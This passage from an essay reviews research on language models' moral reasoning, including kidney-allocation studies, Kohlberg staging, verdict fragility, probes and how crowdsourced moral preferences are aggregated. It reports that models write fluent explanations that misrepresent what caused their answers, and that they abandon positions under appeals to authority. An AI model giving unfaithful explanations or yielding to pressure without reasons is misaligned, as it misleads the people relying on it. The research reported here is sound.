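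If a person chooses harm and promise-keeping while a language model chooses harm and respect, the overlap is one third. On the commonsense items, the overlap averaged 0.350 between a person and a language model and 0.420 between two people.

This gap is small. Two people who judge the same action typically share fewer than half of the principles that either cites, so A's family would also hear somewhat different reasons from two doctors. The human figure comes from only five annotators with a broadly Central European background, and another five might easily shift it by a few hundredths. The 0.350 figure also combines the three leading models with four smaller ones, so it doesn't show how close the leading models come by themselves.

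The kinds of reasons chosen are better evidence that people and language models differ. In one item, a driver is asked whether to pay cash at the toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the language models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every language model marked it as morally wrong. Across the items on duties and excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant", at 37.9 per cent, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time. People also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle on these items, and the language models cited it much less.

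Stealing a car is wrong, but that doesn't explain why a thief still owes the toll, and someone contesting the verdict would end up arguing about the theft. The three leading models also differed from each other. Gemini matched about as many majority verdicts as Claude, but its mix of reasons was considerably further from people's, so a developer can't judge the quality of a model's reasons from the accuracy of its verdicts. Machidon and colleagues compare only answers and stated reasons, and they say that overlap in reasons is not evidence about what caused an answer.

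### The same judgment but a different decision

Language models do the opposite on kidney allocation, agreeing with people about a consideration but then deciding differently. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave twelve language models the questions from an earlier study of people. The questions compare Patient A, who has no history of unhealthy behaviour, with Patient B, who drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly. The researchers tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning before answering.

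On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the language models rated it at 4.43. Both groups then chose whether to give the kidney to A, give it to B, or decide at random. Most people gave it to A. The language models overwhelmingly preferred to decide at random, and endorsed the view that it would be unfair to decide based on B's behaviour. Turning on longer reasoning raised most models' ratings of responsibility but, if anything, moved their decisions further from people's.

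A random draw may well be the fairer policy, but it makes the decision hard to work out from what the language model says about B. A paragraph that dwells on B's drinking suggests that the drinking counted against B, when it made little or no difference to who got the kidney. In a readable model, a consideration that the system mentions but doesn't use has a weight of zero, which anyone can see in the table.

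Hosseini and colleagues asked the language models to answer as if they were study participants, so a hospital that asked for advice directly might get different answers. They also tested the judgment of responsibility as a rating rather than as an explanation of the decision, so we can't tell from their results whether any particular explanation is faithful.

### Principled language

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked at how sophisticated models' stated reasons sound. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages. At the lowest stages, people reason about punishment and self-interest. By stage 4 they appeal to social rules, and at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles such as universal rights.

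Kasat and colleagues gave thirteen language models six classic dilemmas, each worded in three ways, and collected over 600 responses. Other language models then assigned each response a stage of moral development. They put 86 per cent at stages 5 and 6, whereas Kasat and colleagues expect only about a fifth of human responses at those stages and about half at stage 4. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, had an average stage of 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally produces such reasoning.

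Some models also made choices that did not fit their reasons, although reasons and choices were broadly aligned across all the models. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps, with reasons at stages 5 and 6 but choices that Kasat and colleagues consider more typical of stages 3 and 4. These gaps bear on faithfulness, because a choice that doesn't follow from the stated reasons was probably produced by something else. However, Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife, and someone at any stage can argue for either answer. Assigning a stage to the choice alone therefore requires a further judgment, which could make reasons and choices appear mismatched when they aren't.

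There are other reasons for caution. The three language models that served as judges gave similar average stages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but they may all score the same vocabulary highly, and no human raters checked their scores. Psychologists dispute Kohlberg's theory. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge a possible circularity, because developers train language models to produce the kind of principled language that defines the highest stages. They also report inconsistent figures for how far the models' stages are from people's. On a scale where 0 means identical, they give a range of 0.20 to 0.76 in one place and put every model above 0.60 in another. Calculating the same measure from their overall percentages gives about 0.36.

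Kasat and colleagues also take the similar stages across all six dilemmas as a sign that the models aren't responding to the details. But two stage 5 responses can rest on different considerations, such as the wife's right to life in one and the value of keeping a promise in the other. Those considerations matter more than the stage to someone contesting a decision.

### Changing the story

In the first kidney example, staff could test an explanation by entering B again without any dependents. Researchers can test a language model's explanation in much the same way. They change one detail in a story and, if the verdict changes, check whether the explanation mentions that detail.

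Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) come close to testing faithfulness in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, though that was not their aim. They collected 2,939 personal conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They had a language model alter each post while preserving the underlying conflict, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged who was at fault.

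Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, no more than asking the same question again did. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 per cent. Someone who describes a quarrel in the third person may therefore get a different verdict from someone who describes the same quarrel in the first person. A readable model would give both people the same verdict if the features in its table were the same, but the wording could also affect the language model that fills in the table.

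Such changes can affect the models' explanations. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for tea, since caffeine often makes her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude explained that he was "overstepping boundaries", and DeepSeek explained that he had tried to influence her decision instead of respecting her autonomy.

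He had done the same in the original post, so these reasons can't explain why the verdict changed. The new sentence or the loss of his question must have contributed, but neither appears in the quoted explanations. Perhaps the sentence makes the man sound less considerate, and the language models reasonably interpreted his behaviour in that light, but a faithful explanation would include that. This is a single story, on which the models changed their verdicts unusually easily. Running the same check on the thousands of other altered posts would show how often explanations leave out the detail that changed the verdict.

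Van Nuenen and Sachdeva normally asked for the verdict first and then the explanation. A language model produces its text one piece at a time, so an explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it. When the researchers also tried asking for the explanation first, 22.8 per cent of verdicts on the unaltered posts changed.

Asking for reasons before the verdict may change verdicts only because it changes the format. The researchers also tried moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation, while keeping the verdict before the explanation. This changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts. For GPT-4.1 it changed 39 per cent, compared with 21 per cent when the reasons came first. A better test of whether the written reasons affect the verdict would keep the format fixed, edit the reasons, and see whether the verdict changes.

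Models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude, changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts across these experiments. They double-checked their conclusions more often in the scenarios where their verdicts were least stable, probably because those scenarios were harder.

Some of the more detailed results are less reliable. For instance, the researchers report two different rates, 30.2 and 54.0 per cent, for how often a verdict of "no one at fault" changes.

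Kasat and colleagues cite more direct evidence on faithfulness, from studies that do not focus on moral questions. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that language models can write fluent reasoning that misrepresents what caused their answers, and Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same in newer reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume an explanation is faithful just because the model wrote it before the answer, though these findings don't establish how often explanations are unfaithful in moral cases.

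### Looking inside language models

Researchers can also examine the network while it produces its reasons. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had language models write four steps of moral reasoning before answering. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as Kant's ethics of duty and utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on overall well-being.

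The highest-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps more than half the time. This is less erratic than it sounds, because the leading theory in a step typically received only about 35 points, so a small shift in emphasis can put a different theory in the lead.

Huang and colleagues then trained a *linear probe* on two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read information from a network's internal activity:

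predicted shares = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is a list of 8,192 numbers that describes the state of one layer of the network at the end of a reasoning step. The probe learns W and b, and the softmax function turns the result into five shares that add up to 1. At the best layer, the probe's error was 17 to 22 per cent lower than the error from always predicting the average shares for that step.

The networks therefore contain some information about which kind of moral reason is involved. But Huang and colleagues took h from the end of the step, after the model had written the text. Any network that keeps track of what it has just written should contain this information, whether or not it uses the information to reach a verdict.

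To test for influence, they changed the internal activity by adding a vector v, scaled by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

They calculated the vector v from the difference between reasoning that stuck to one theory and reasoning that moved between theories. Without v, answers that came from more consistent reasoning were slightly more accurate in both models, by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. Adding v increased this advantage to 4.0 points in Qwen and eliminated it in Llama. These effects are small and conflicting, and they could be due to compression, because the researchers compressed only the altered models.

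A simpler experiment in the same study gives better evidence on whether written reasons matter. Huang and colleagues gave 100 moral scenarios to six OpenAI models. When the models reasoned in steps, they answered 60.8 per cent correctly if they could use any ethical theory and 53.4 per cent if they were told to use a single one. Without the steps, the restriction made almost no difference (53.8 against 54.0 per cent). This is some evidence that the written steps affect the answers, because otherwise it would be odd for the restriction to matter only when the models wrote them. It doesn't show that any one of the stated reasons was decisive.

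In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked at individual neurons in a much smaller model. They used Transluce, a tool that lists active neurons and automatically describes what each responds to. On 54 moral prompts, about 5 per cent of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. In versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, the most active of these neurons typically ranked third by activity among all those listed. In the more general moral questions and the role-playing scenarios, it typically ranked ninth.

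Dasdan and colleagues explicitly reject reading the 5 per cent as a sign that ethics hardly enters into the model's answers. Many neurons without ethical descriptions could carry out moral reasoning together, and a very active neuron may have no effect on the verdict. Dasdan and colleagues only observed activity and did not intervene on it, but they cite studies in which other researchers changed the output by altering internal directions associated with moral concepts, so such interventions are possible.

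To answer A's family, researchers would have to locate whatever in the network represents B's nephews, remove it, and check whether the recommendation switches to A. They would also have to remove something the explanation doesn't mention, such as B's age, to see whether it mattered more. For a hospital that wanted this information for every decision, changing the patient's file and asking the model again would be much easier.

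### Do a language model's judgments add up?

If a language model combined considerations in a simple way, researchers could write a table of weights for the model itself. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten language models judge a person's acts by adding them up.

In the first stage, each model compared two people at a time, each described by one act, such as returning a lost wallet, and picked the morally better person. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elo ratings work like Bradley-Terry scores, except that a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of being picked.

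In the second stage, the models compared people who were each described by two acts. If the models simply add up the two acts, the sum of the acts' ratings should predict the person's rating. This sum explained 73 per cent of the variation in the ratings of 160 people. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, because each model compared each person only about fifteen times.

The models also all departed from adding in the same way, by giving extra credit for an extreme virtue. Suppose one person ran into a burning building to save a stranger but also punched a friend in an argument, while another did two small kindnesses. When the sums were practically equal, every model rated people of the first kind higher, by an average of 35 Elo points, which corresponds to choosing them about 55 per cent of the time.

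In each of five comparisons of this kind, the ratings of all ten models favoured the same person. Twenty-five people judged the same comparisons and agreed with the models 62 per cent of the time. A family that consulted several language models might therefore mistake the models' agreement for a consensus among people.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's answers fit together and did not examine its stated reasons. Their results suggest that a short table could summarise most of what these language models do with two acts, if it included a bonus for extreme virtue. Agrawal and colleagues found missing principles in human judgment in much the same way. But such a table would still be a post-hoc explanation, with the problems Rudin describes, because the language model would make its decisions by other means.

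### The strongest case for language models

The best argument for using language models' own explanations is that they can cover many relevant considerations. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers listed what a good analysis of each dilemma should include. Leading models had covered only around 60 to 75 per cent of these points, which made them look rather weak. Zhu and Lazar objected that the models had written essays, while the philosophers had written checklists, and nobody puts every relevant consideration into an essay. They therefore asked the models for checklists too.

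| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its essays | Covered by its checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' checklists also contained many points that the philosophers' lacked. In the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have contributed the most points of their own, eleven models together still added 5,748 points, against 2,542 that only the philosophers had. Some of the models' additions concerned dignity, humiliation or manipulation, but 2,559 were about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Such points are good advice for writing an analysis, but they don't show which facts about the case matter.

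Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did almost as well as the leading ones, which is also a little suspicious. Moral considerations may be easy to list, or the language model that judged the checklists may have accepted vague points as matches too often. One could test the second explanation by scoring each checklist against the philosophers' points for a different dilemma, where it should do badly.

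Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific. They had language models rewrite 44 per cent of them in more general terms, which raised the average essay score from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. The rewriting removes some unfair demands, but it also gives more credit for general remarks. In the kidney case, "discusses the effect on others" is easier to satisfy than "notices that the boys have already lost their mother".

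Even with these reservations, the breadth is impressive compared with kidney models that have four or five features. Zhu and Lazar make a convincing case that language models can identify many relevant considerations, but they leave open whether the models reach their judgments for the right reasons. Models released since these studies may do better.

A language model can also hold a conversation. If A's family says that a relative has offered to take in B's nephews, the model can discuss this straight away, while a table can't take it into account unless it has a suitable feature. But arguing with a system is only useful if it responds to good arguments. Huang and colleagues challenged Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on 40 of their answers, using three kinds of pressure for each. The models reported changing their position, at least in part, in more than three quarters of the attempts. Appeals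 to authority worked almost every time, so a family that cited an eminent doctor might win the argument without giving a new reason.

This weakness is a good reason to pair a language model with a readable model. The language model would read B's letter, suggest considerations the table leaves out, and answer the family's questions in ordinary language. The readable model would make the decision. If the family reported the relative's offer, staff could verify it, enter a new number of dependents, and recalculate. Mentioning an eminent doctor would not affect the decision, because the table has no entry for it.

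The pair would also make faithfulness much easier to check. If the language model wrote that B's drinking had counted against her, anyone could check the table to see whether it had. A program could check every explanation this way before the family received it. The language model could still misread the letter, and some cases would depend on a consideration that nobody had included. Kwon and colleagues found that such a combination could predict judgments about the fishing hook that GPT-4 alone got wrong. They measured the accuracy of its predictions, so someone would still have to test how often a language model adds reasons that aren't in the table when it puts the table into words.

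## Whose judgments should be modelled when people disagree and change their minds?

A hospital that pairs a language model with an interpretable one still has to decide whose judgments set the interpretable model's weights. One person might answer the same questions differently next week. If the hospital uses many people's judgments, somebody has to combine views that favour different patients.

### The same choice on different days

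In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people on different days which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 of these choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of these pairs and people to disagree on the other three. They analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. The features and schedule match those in the data Cousins and colleagues used to test their two-stage model, so the two papers probably draw on largely the same participants.

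Boerstler and colleagues define *stability* as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their most common answer. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable. In the second study, average stability was at least 99 per cent on each of the easy pairs, but only 86, 86 and 88 per cent on the contested ones. In the first study, only one pair divided people as much as the researchers intended, and average stability on it was 90 per cent. Five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six pairs, while a few were close to 50 per cent stable on a contested pair, the lowest possible value.

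People changed their answers most often on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each person's choices and found that people switched more often when their scores for the two patients in a contested pair were closer. Inattention doesn't seem to be the main cause, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years and had an elderly dependent, while the second would gain 20 years and had none. People took an average of 13.7 seconds to give their unusual answer to this pair and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one.

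### How accurate can a model of one person be?

A model that gives one answer per pair can't do better than always predicting the person's usual answer, so stability sets a ceiling on its accuracy. In the second study, stability averaged 99.3 per cent over the three easy pairs and 86.7 over the three contested ones. If contested pairs make up a fraction c of the questions, then

highest possible accuracy = 99.3 − 12.6 × c

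With equal numbers of easy and contested pairs, the ceiling is 93 per cent. The 90 per cent that Cousins and colleagues report may therefore be close to the best any model could achieve, although nobody has measured how many of their randomly generated pairs were hard. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because chance inflates measured stability. Someone who answered a pair by coin toss all twenty times would still match their own most common answer about 59 per cent of the time.

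Asking only once is riskier than it looks from the 12 to 14 per cent figure. Someone who gives their usual answer 87 per cent of the time has about a 23 per cent chance (2 × 0.87 × 0.13) of giving different answers on two randomly chosen days. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls are the most informative about how a person weighs the features, so researchers can't avoid the problem by sticking to easy pairs.

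They also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on about 74 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because each session supplied at most 60 choices, whereas the models of different people used all of a person's sessions, so the first figure contains more fitting error. A better comparison is with simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule. Their session models agreed 88 per cent of the time, which suggests that real people do change how they decide from day to day, though less than the 80 per cent figure alone implies.

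### Noise, learning and indecision

Suppose two people each judge the same pair ten times:

- Person 1: A A A B B B B B B B
- Person 2: B A B B A B B A B B

Both people's answers are 70 per cent stable. Person 1 seems to have reconsidered and changed their mind, in which case the hospital should use the later answers. Person 2 might be careless, and then their most common answer is a reasonable guess at what they think. Or person 2 might be undecided, with no settled answer to discover.

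Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate these cases in a larger study. The 404 people they analysed completed three to five sessions and changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. In one group of 147 people, the answers and the fitted models were relatively stable, and over the sessions these people relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought, in which case their later answers would be the better guide, or they may have been getting tired, in which case the earlier ones would be. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle which explanation is right. Conversation sometimes can, since four of the kidney interviewees changed their view of a feature while explaining it.

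Another 153 people were unstable in both respects. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the stable one. A system built from such models would therefore represent decided people more accurately than undecided ones, regardless of who had thought harder.

### Letting people say "undecided"

Most of these surveys force participants to pick a patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 62 people fifteen questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, and let them choose to flip a coin instead. Another 60 people answered the same questions without the coin option. The first group chose the coin 30 per cent of the time.

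People who wanted the coin tended to favour the more popular patient but did not want to act on that leaning. That patient received 62 per cent of the answers in the group offered the coin and 83 per cent in the group without it. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of those who wanted the coin chose the more popular patient when they couldn't have it.

McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. If an explanation were based on a model fitted to the forced choices, the other patient's family would be told that the extra drink decided the matter, even though most participants would not have let it.

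To model indecision, McElfresh and colleagues give "undecided" a score of its own, which competes with the scores for the two patients. In the version where people are undecided because the patients seem too close,

P(undecided) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^(−d))

Here d is the difference between the patients' scores, and a higher λ means the person needs a bigger difference before choosing. In the first kidney example, A scored 2.0 and B scored 2.2. If λ is 1, the person has a 0.57 probability of being undecided, 0.26 of choosing B and 0.17 of choosing A. If the difference were 3 instead, the probability of being undecided would fall to 0.12. Reporting that the person is probably undecided but leans slightly towards B is more informative than reporting the ordinary model's 0.55 probability for B.

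Other versions represent people who are undecided because both patients seem very deserving, because neither does, or because neither is better in every respect. In a second survey, 106 people used the coin at least once. The version based on closeness fitted best for 29 of them, the one about two deserving patients for 22, and a standard choice model for only 5. A neural network fitted best for 30 but doesn't show why they hesitated. Each person's model was fitted to twenty answers, so the classification of any individual is uncertain, but one account of indecision evidently doesn't suit everybody.

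Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict. In the kidney example, A's extra years counted 0.8 and B's dependents 1.0. The Bradley-Terry rule treats this choice the same as one between two patients who differ only in a minor respect worth 0.2, because the difference in both cases is 0.2. Flanigan and Si's model keeps the considerations on each side separate, so it can represent the first choice as a conflict between two weighty reasons and the second as one where hardly anything is at stake. A family that loses a close conflict could then be told that the reasons on its side were strong.

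Flanigan and Si coded the transcripts of the twenty kidney interviews and found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, in 18. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si's simulations also suggest that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their weights.

Asking language models is a poor substitute for asking people which decisions they would hesitate over. The models tested in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) expressed indecision much less often than people did. Hosseini and colleagues tested models on cases involving patients with unhealthy habits, and those models chose a random draw far more often than people did.

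### Differences between countries

People whose moral judgments are stable still disagree with each other, partly along national lines. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries in the Moral Machine data and found three broad clusters. The preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in the "Southern" cluster, which includes much of Latin America. Respondents from the Southern cluster showed a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

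Some differences correlated with institutions and culture. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were less forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality more strongly favoured people of high status over people of low status. These are averages over people who chose to visit a website, most of them young, educated men, so they may not describe each country as a whole. But they show that a single worldwide set of weights would depend on how many visitors came from each country.

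### Merging people into one model

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to combine everyone's judgments. It used 18 million Moral Machine choices to fit a weighted sum for each of 1.3 million visitors, then averaged all the weights. For a new dilemma, the system picks the option that scores highest with the average weights. Averaging in advance makes the system fast, which matters when a car's brakes have failed and there is no time to run 1.3 million models.

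Averaging people's weights differs from taking a vote. Suppose three people consider the two kidney patients. A would gain four more years than B, and B has two more dependents than A.

| | Weight per life-year | Weight per dependent | A's lead over B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 | A |
| Person 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 | A |
| Person 3 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 − 4.6 = −4.6 | B |
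| Average weights | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6 | B |

A majority vote gives the kidney to A, but averaging the weights gives it to B because person 3's weight on dependents is so large. That weight may be large because person 3 cares more, which could justify the result, or because person 3 answers more consistently than the others, which also increases weights fitted to choices. The outcome can also depend on a step that seems technical. If the hospital rescales each person's weights to the same overall length before averaging them, A wins by a wide margin.

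The two methods may seldom disagree in practice. Noothigattu and colleagues compared their averaged model with a simulated vote among the individual models, and both chose the same option in 98.2 per cent of two-way dilemmas. But the voters were models, each fitted to about fourteen choices, so the test doesn't show how often the averaged model would match a vote among the actual visitors.

They also proved that a wide range of voting rules would all accept the option that scores highest in the merged model. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this result to other definitions of when one option beats another, including when a majority prefers it. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose among those rules, but only after averaging has removed the disagreement between people. In the three-person example, the rules would all accept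 B.

Averaging also tends to give minorities less than a proportional say. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) imagine a population of two groups, each with uniform views, and treat each group's weights as an arrow of length one. The angle between the arrows determines how often the groups disagree. By their formula, a minority of 30 per cent gets its way in about 26 per cent of disputes if the groups agree on half of all cases, and in about 13 per cent if they agree on only one case in six. The majority can also exaggerate its views so that the average matches its own position.

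A majority vote would be worse for the minority, which would lose every dispute. Feffer and colleagues discuss an alternative called random dictatorship, in which the system draws one participant at random and follows that person's weights. A minority of 30 per cent then wins 30 per cent of disputes, and nobody gains by exaggerating. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance. It has an unusual advantage for explanation, because the family would be given reasons that a real person holds.

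### Reasons that nobody holds

The merged model in the table treats one dependent as worth three years of life, while persons 1 and 2 think a dependent is worth less than one year. If the hospital tells A's family that B's two dependents outweighed A's four extra years, it describes the model's calculation accurately. But none of the three people would have given that explanation, because persons 1 and 2 would have chosen A and person 3 ignores life-years.

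Opposite views can also cancel out. Suppose half the participants favour patients who will be able to work after the transplant, while the other half, equally strongly, favour patients who won't, on the grounds that these patients have fewer other ways to improve their lives. The average weight on work is then zero, so the explanation would be that work played no part, although every participant thinks it matters.

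A vote is easier to explain truthfully if the hospital reports that two of three people would choose A, mainly for the extra years, and one would choose B because of B's dependents. Even then, people on the winning side may have different reasons. Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each person ranks the patients consistently, so the hospital would need a further rule for choosing among three or more patients.

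As a compromise, Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that future work could summarise the public as a small number of models instead of one. In the example, persons 1 and 2 could share a model that mostly counts years, and person 3 would have another. The reasons drawn from each model would then resemble those of the people it represents.

### Whose model should the hospital use?

**One model per person** avoids merging people's judgments. In the larger stability study, models trained on each person separately made fewer errors than a language model trained on everyone's choices together, though they were also different types of model. Individual models suit an assistant that helps a particular doctor apply their own views consistently. A hospital would still have to decide whose views should determine a patient's treatment, and it would be hard to justify a system whose answer depends on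 which doctor is on duty.

**One model per community** fits decisions that people already make collectively. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which Swiss residents' views on self-driving cars differed from those of people in other countries, which is a reason not to import weights from abroad. A community can also be an organisation, such as 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project in which a few dozen of the charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and employees made choices for the models to learn from, many of them answering up to a hundred questions. The resulting models predicted individual choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. The charity still had to decide who counted as a stakeholder, and a minority within a community faces the same problem as a minority within a country.

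Displaying several models would show staff and families where people disagree. Two models that favour A for different reasons give a stronger basis for the decision than one average, and if the models split, the hospital can see that the case is contested. But only one patient can receive the kidney. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that representing disagreement does not determine what a system should do with it. The options include equal weighting, seeking consensus, protecting whichever group fares worst, choosing at random, and deliberation, and each reflects a different moral priority. A display is therefore best treated as a way to explain and contest a decision, with the decision rule published separately.

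Modelling experts' judgments is appealing when the public knows little about transplants. McElfresh and colleagues distinguish polling a population from consulting a small panel of representatives, such as medical or policy experts, and test models on panels of twenty survey participants. Experts can correct mistaken beliefs about, say, how long patients survive on dialysis. But their expertise doesn't settle how many years of life a dependent is worth, and they may disagree about that as much as anyone else. It is also unknown whether their answers are more stable, since the stability studies used members of the public who had no personal stake in the outcome.

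### Do answers to dilemmas show what people value?

Critics object that all these methods start from poor evidence. Choosing between two imaginary patients takes a few seconds and has no consequences. Feffer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Conitzer, Brill and Freeman, argue that people need context and local knowledge to take part in such decisions, and that crowdsourced dilemmas remove both. The designers also choose what participants see. The Moral Machine shows a character's gender and profession, which many people think should be irrelevant, but leaves out how likely each person is to die.

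Noothigattu and colleagues concede that their visitors may have been badly informed or may not have thought for long, and that the choice of features is open to dispute. They reply that much of the noise cancels out when a system combines many people's judgments, and that these are mostly faults of a first implementation, which can be avoided by using the judgments of well-informed stakeholders like those at the food charity. They also intend the system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

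Errors cancel out only if they point in different directions. In the example of the three and four weekly drinks, the forced choice pushes most participants the same way, so recruiting a million more would only make the estimate of the misleading weight on alcohol more precise. Letting participants choose a coin flip would fix that problem. Recruiting informed participants reduces errors caused by ignorance, but they face the same forced choice unless the survey changes.

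A more basic difficulty is that some values concern the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose someone wants about 60 of every 100 kidneys to go to parents and the rest to people without children. This person may still lean towards the parent each time they are asked to choose between one parent and one person without children. A model fitted to those answers would give all 100 kidneys to parents whenever the patients were otherwise alike, which the person did not want. Flanigan and Si prove that this can happen in a smaller example with two decisions. They also prove that, for some values of this kind, no number of single comparisons is enough to learn how much the value matters to someone.

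They propose asking people to describe such priorities in their own words and using the answers to interpret their choices, but they have not yet built such a system. A hospital could begin more simply, by showing participants how their own fitted weights would distribute a hundred kidneys and asking whether they accept the result.

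## Does an accurate account of how people judge justify a decision?

Suppose a hospital has decided whose judgments to use, and its model predicts them well. Two patients, C and D, would benefit equally from a kidney. The only difference the model considers is D's twenty-year-old conviction for burglary. The system recommends C. When D asks why, staff answer that the model favours C because people devalue criminals. This may well be accurate, given how participants in the Moral Machine treated criminals. But D could accept the explanation and still think the decision was wrong.

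### Three kinds of reason

The answer D received is an *explanatory reason*, a fact that accounts for why something happened. A *motivating reason* is a consideration that somebody acted on. The participants whose choices set the weights presumably passed over patients like D because they thought something like "he broke into someone's house". They weren't thinking about public attitudes to criminals. A *normative reason* is a consideration that really counts in favour of a decision. If C would live five years longer with the kidney than D, that would probably be a normative reason to give it to C. D disputes that an old burglary is a normative reason, and a survey of what people think can't settle the dispute.

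In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) treat explanatory and motivating reasons as one kind and contrast them with normative reasons. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it. His wish to find out motivated him and explains what he did. But he also knows that his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk, so on balance he should have gone to his doctor.

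Some influences explain people's choices without being anybody's motivating reason, so it helps to keep all three kinds of reason apart. For example, Moral Machine visitors treated large pedestrians more harshly when there was no crossing signal, but the pedestrians' size was probably not anybody's motivating reason.

### The objection, premise by premise

D's complaint can be written as an argument:

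1. An accurate model of moral judgment shows what leads people to their judgments.
2. Something can lead people to a judgment without counting in favour of it.
3. Justifying a decision requires considerations that count in favour of it.
4. So showing that a decision follows from an accurate model of moral judgment does not, by itself, justify the decision.

Premise 1 assumes more than accurate predictions can show, because a weighted sum can predict someone's choices perfectly and still misdescribe how they decide. Rejecting the premise wouldn't help the hospital justify its decision, because the hospital would then lack even an explanation of people's judgments.

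Premise 2 is hard to deny. Babic and colleagues point out that slavery would still be wrong even if a whole population approved of it. They use this to argue against "crowdsourcing" morality and give the Moral Machine as their example. The criticism fits Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system better than the original study, because the system turns the preferences of Moral Machine visitors into decisions, while the study mainly measured those preferences.

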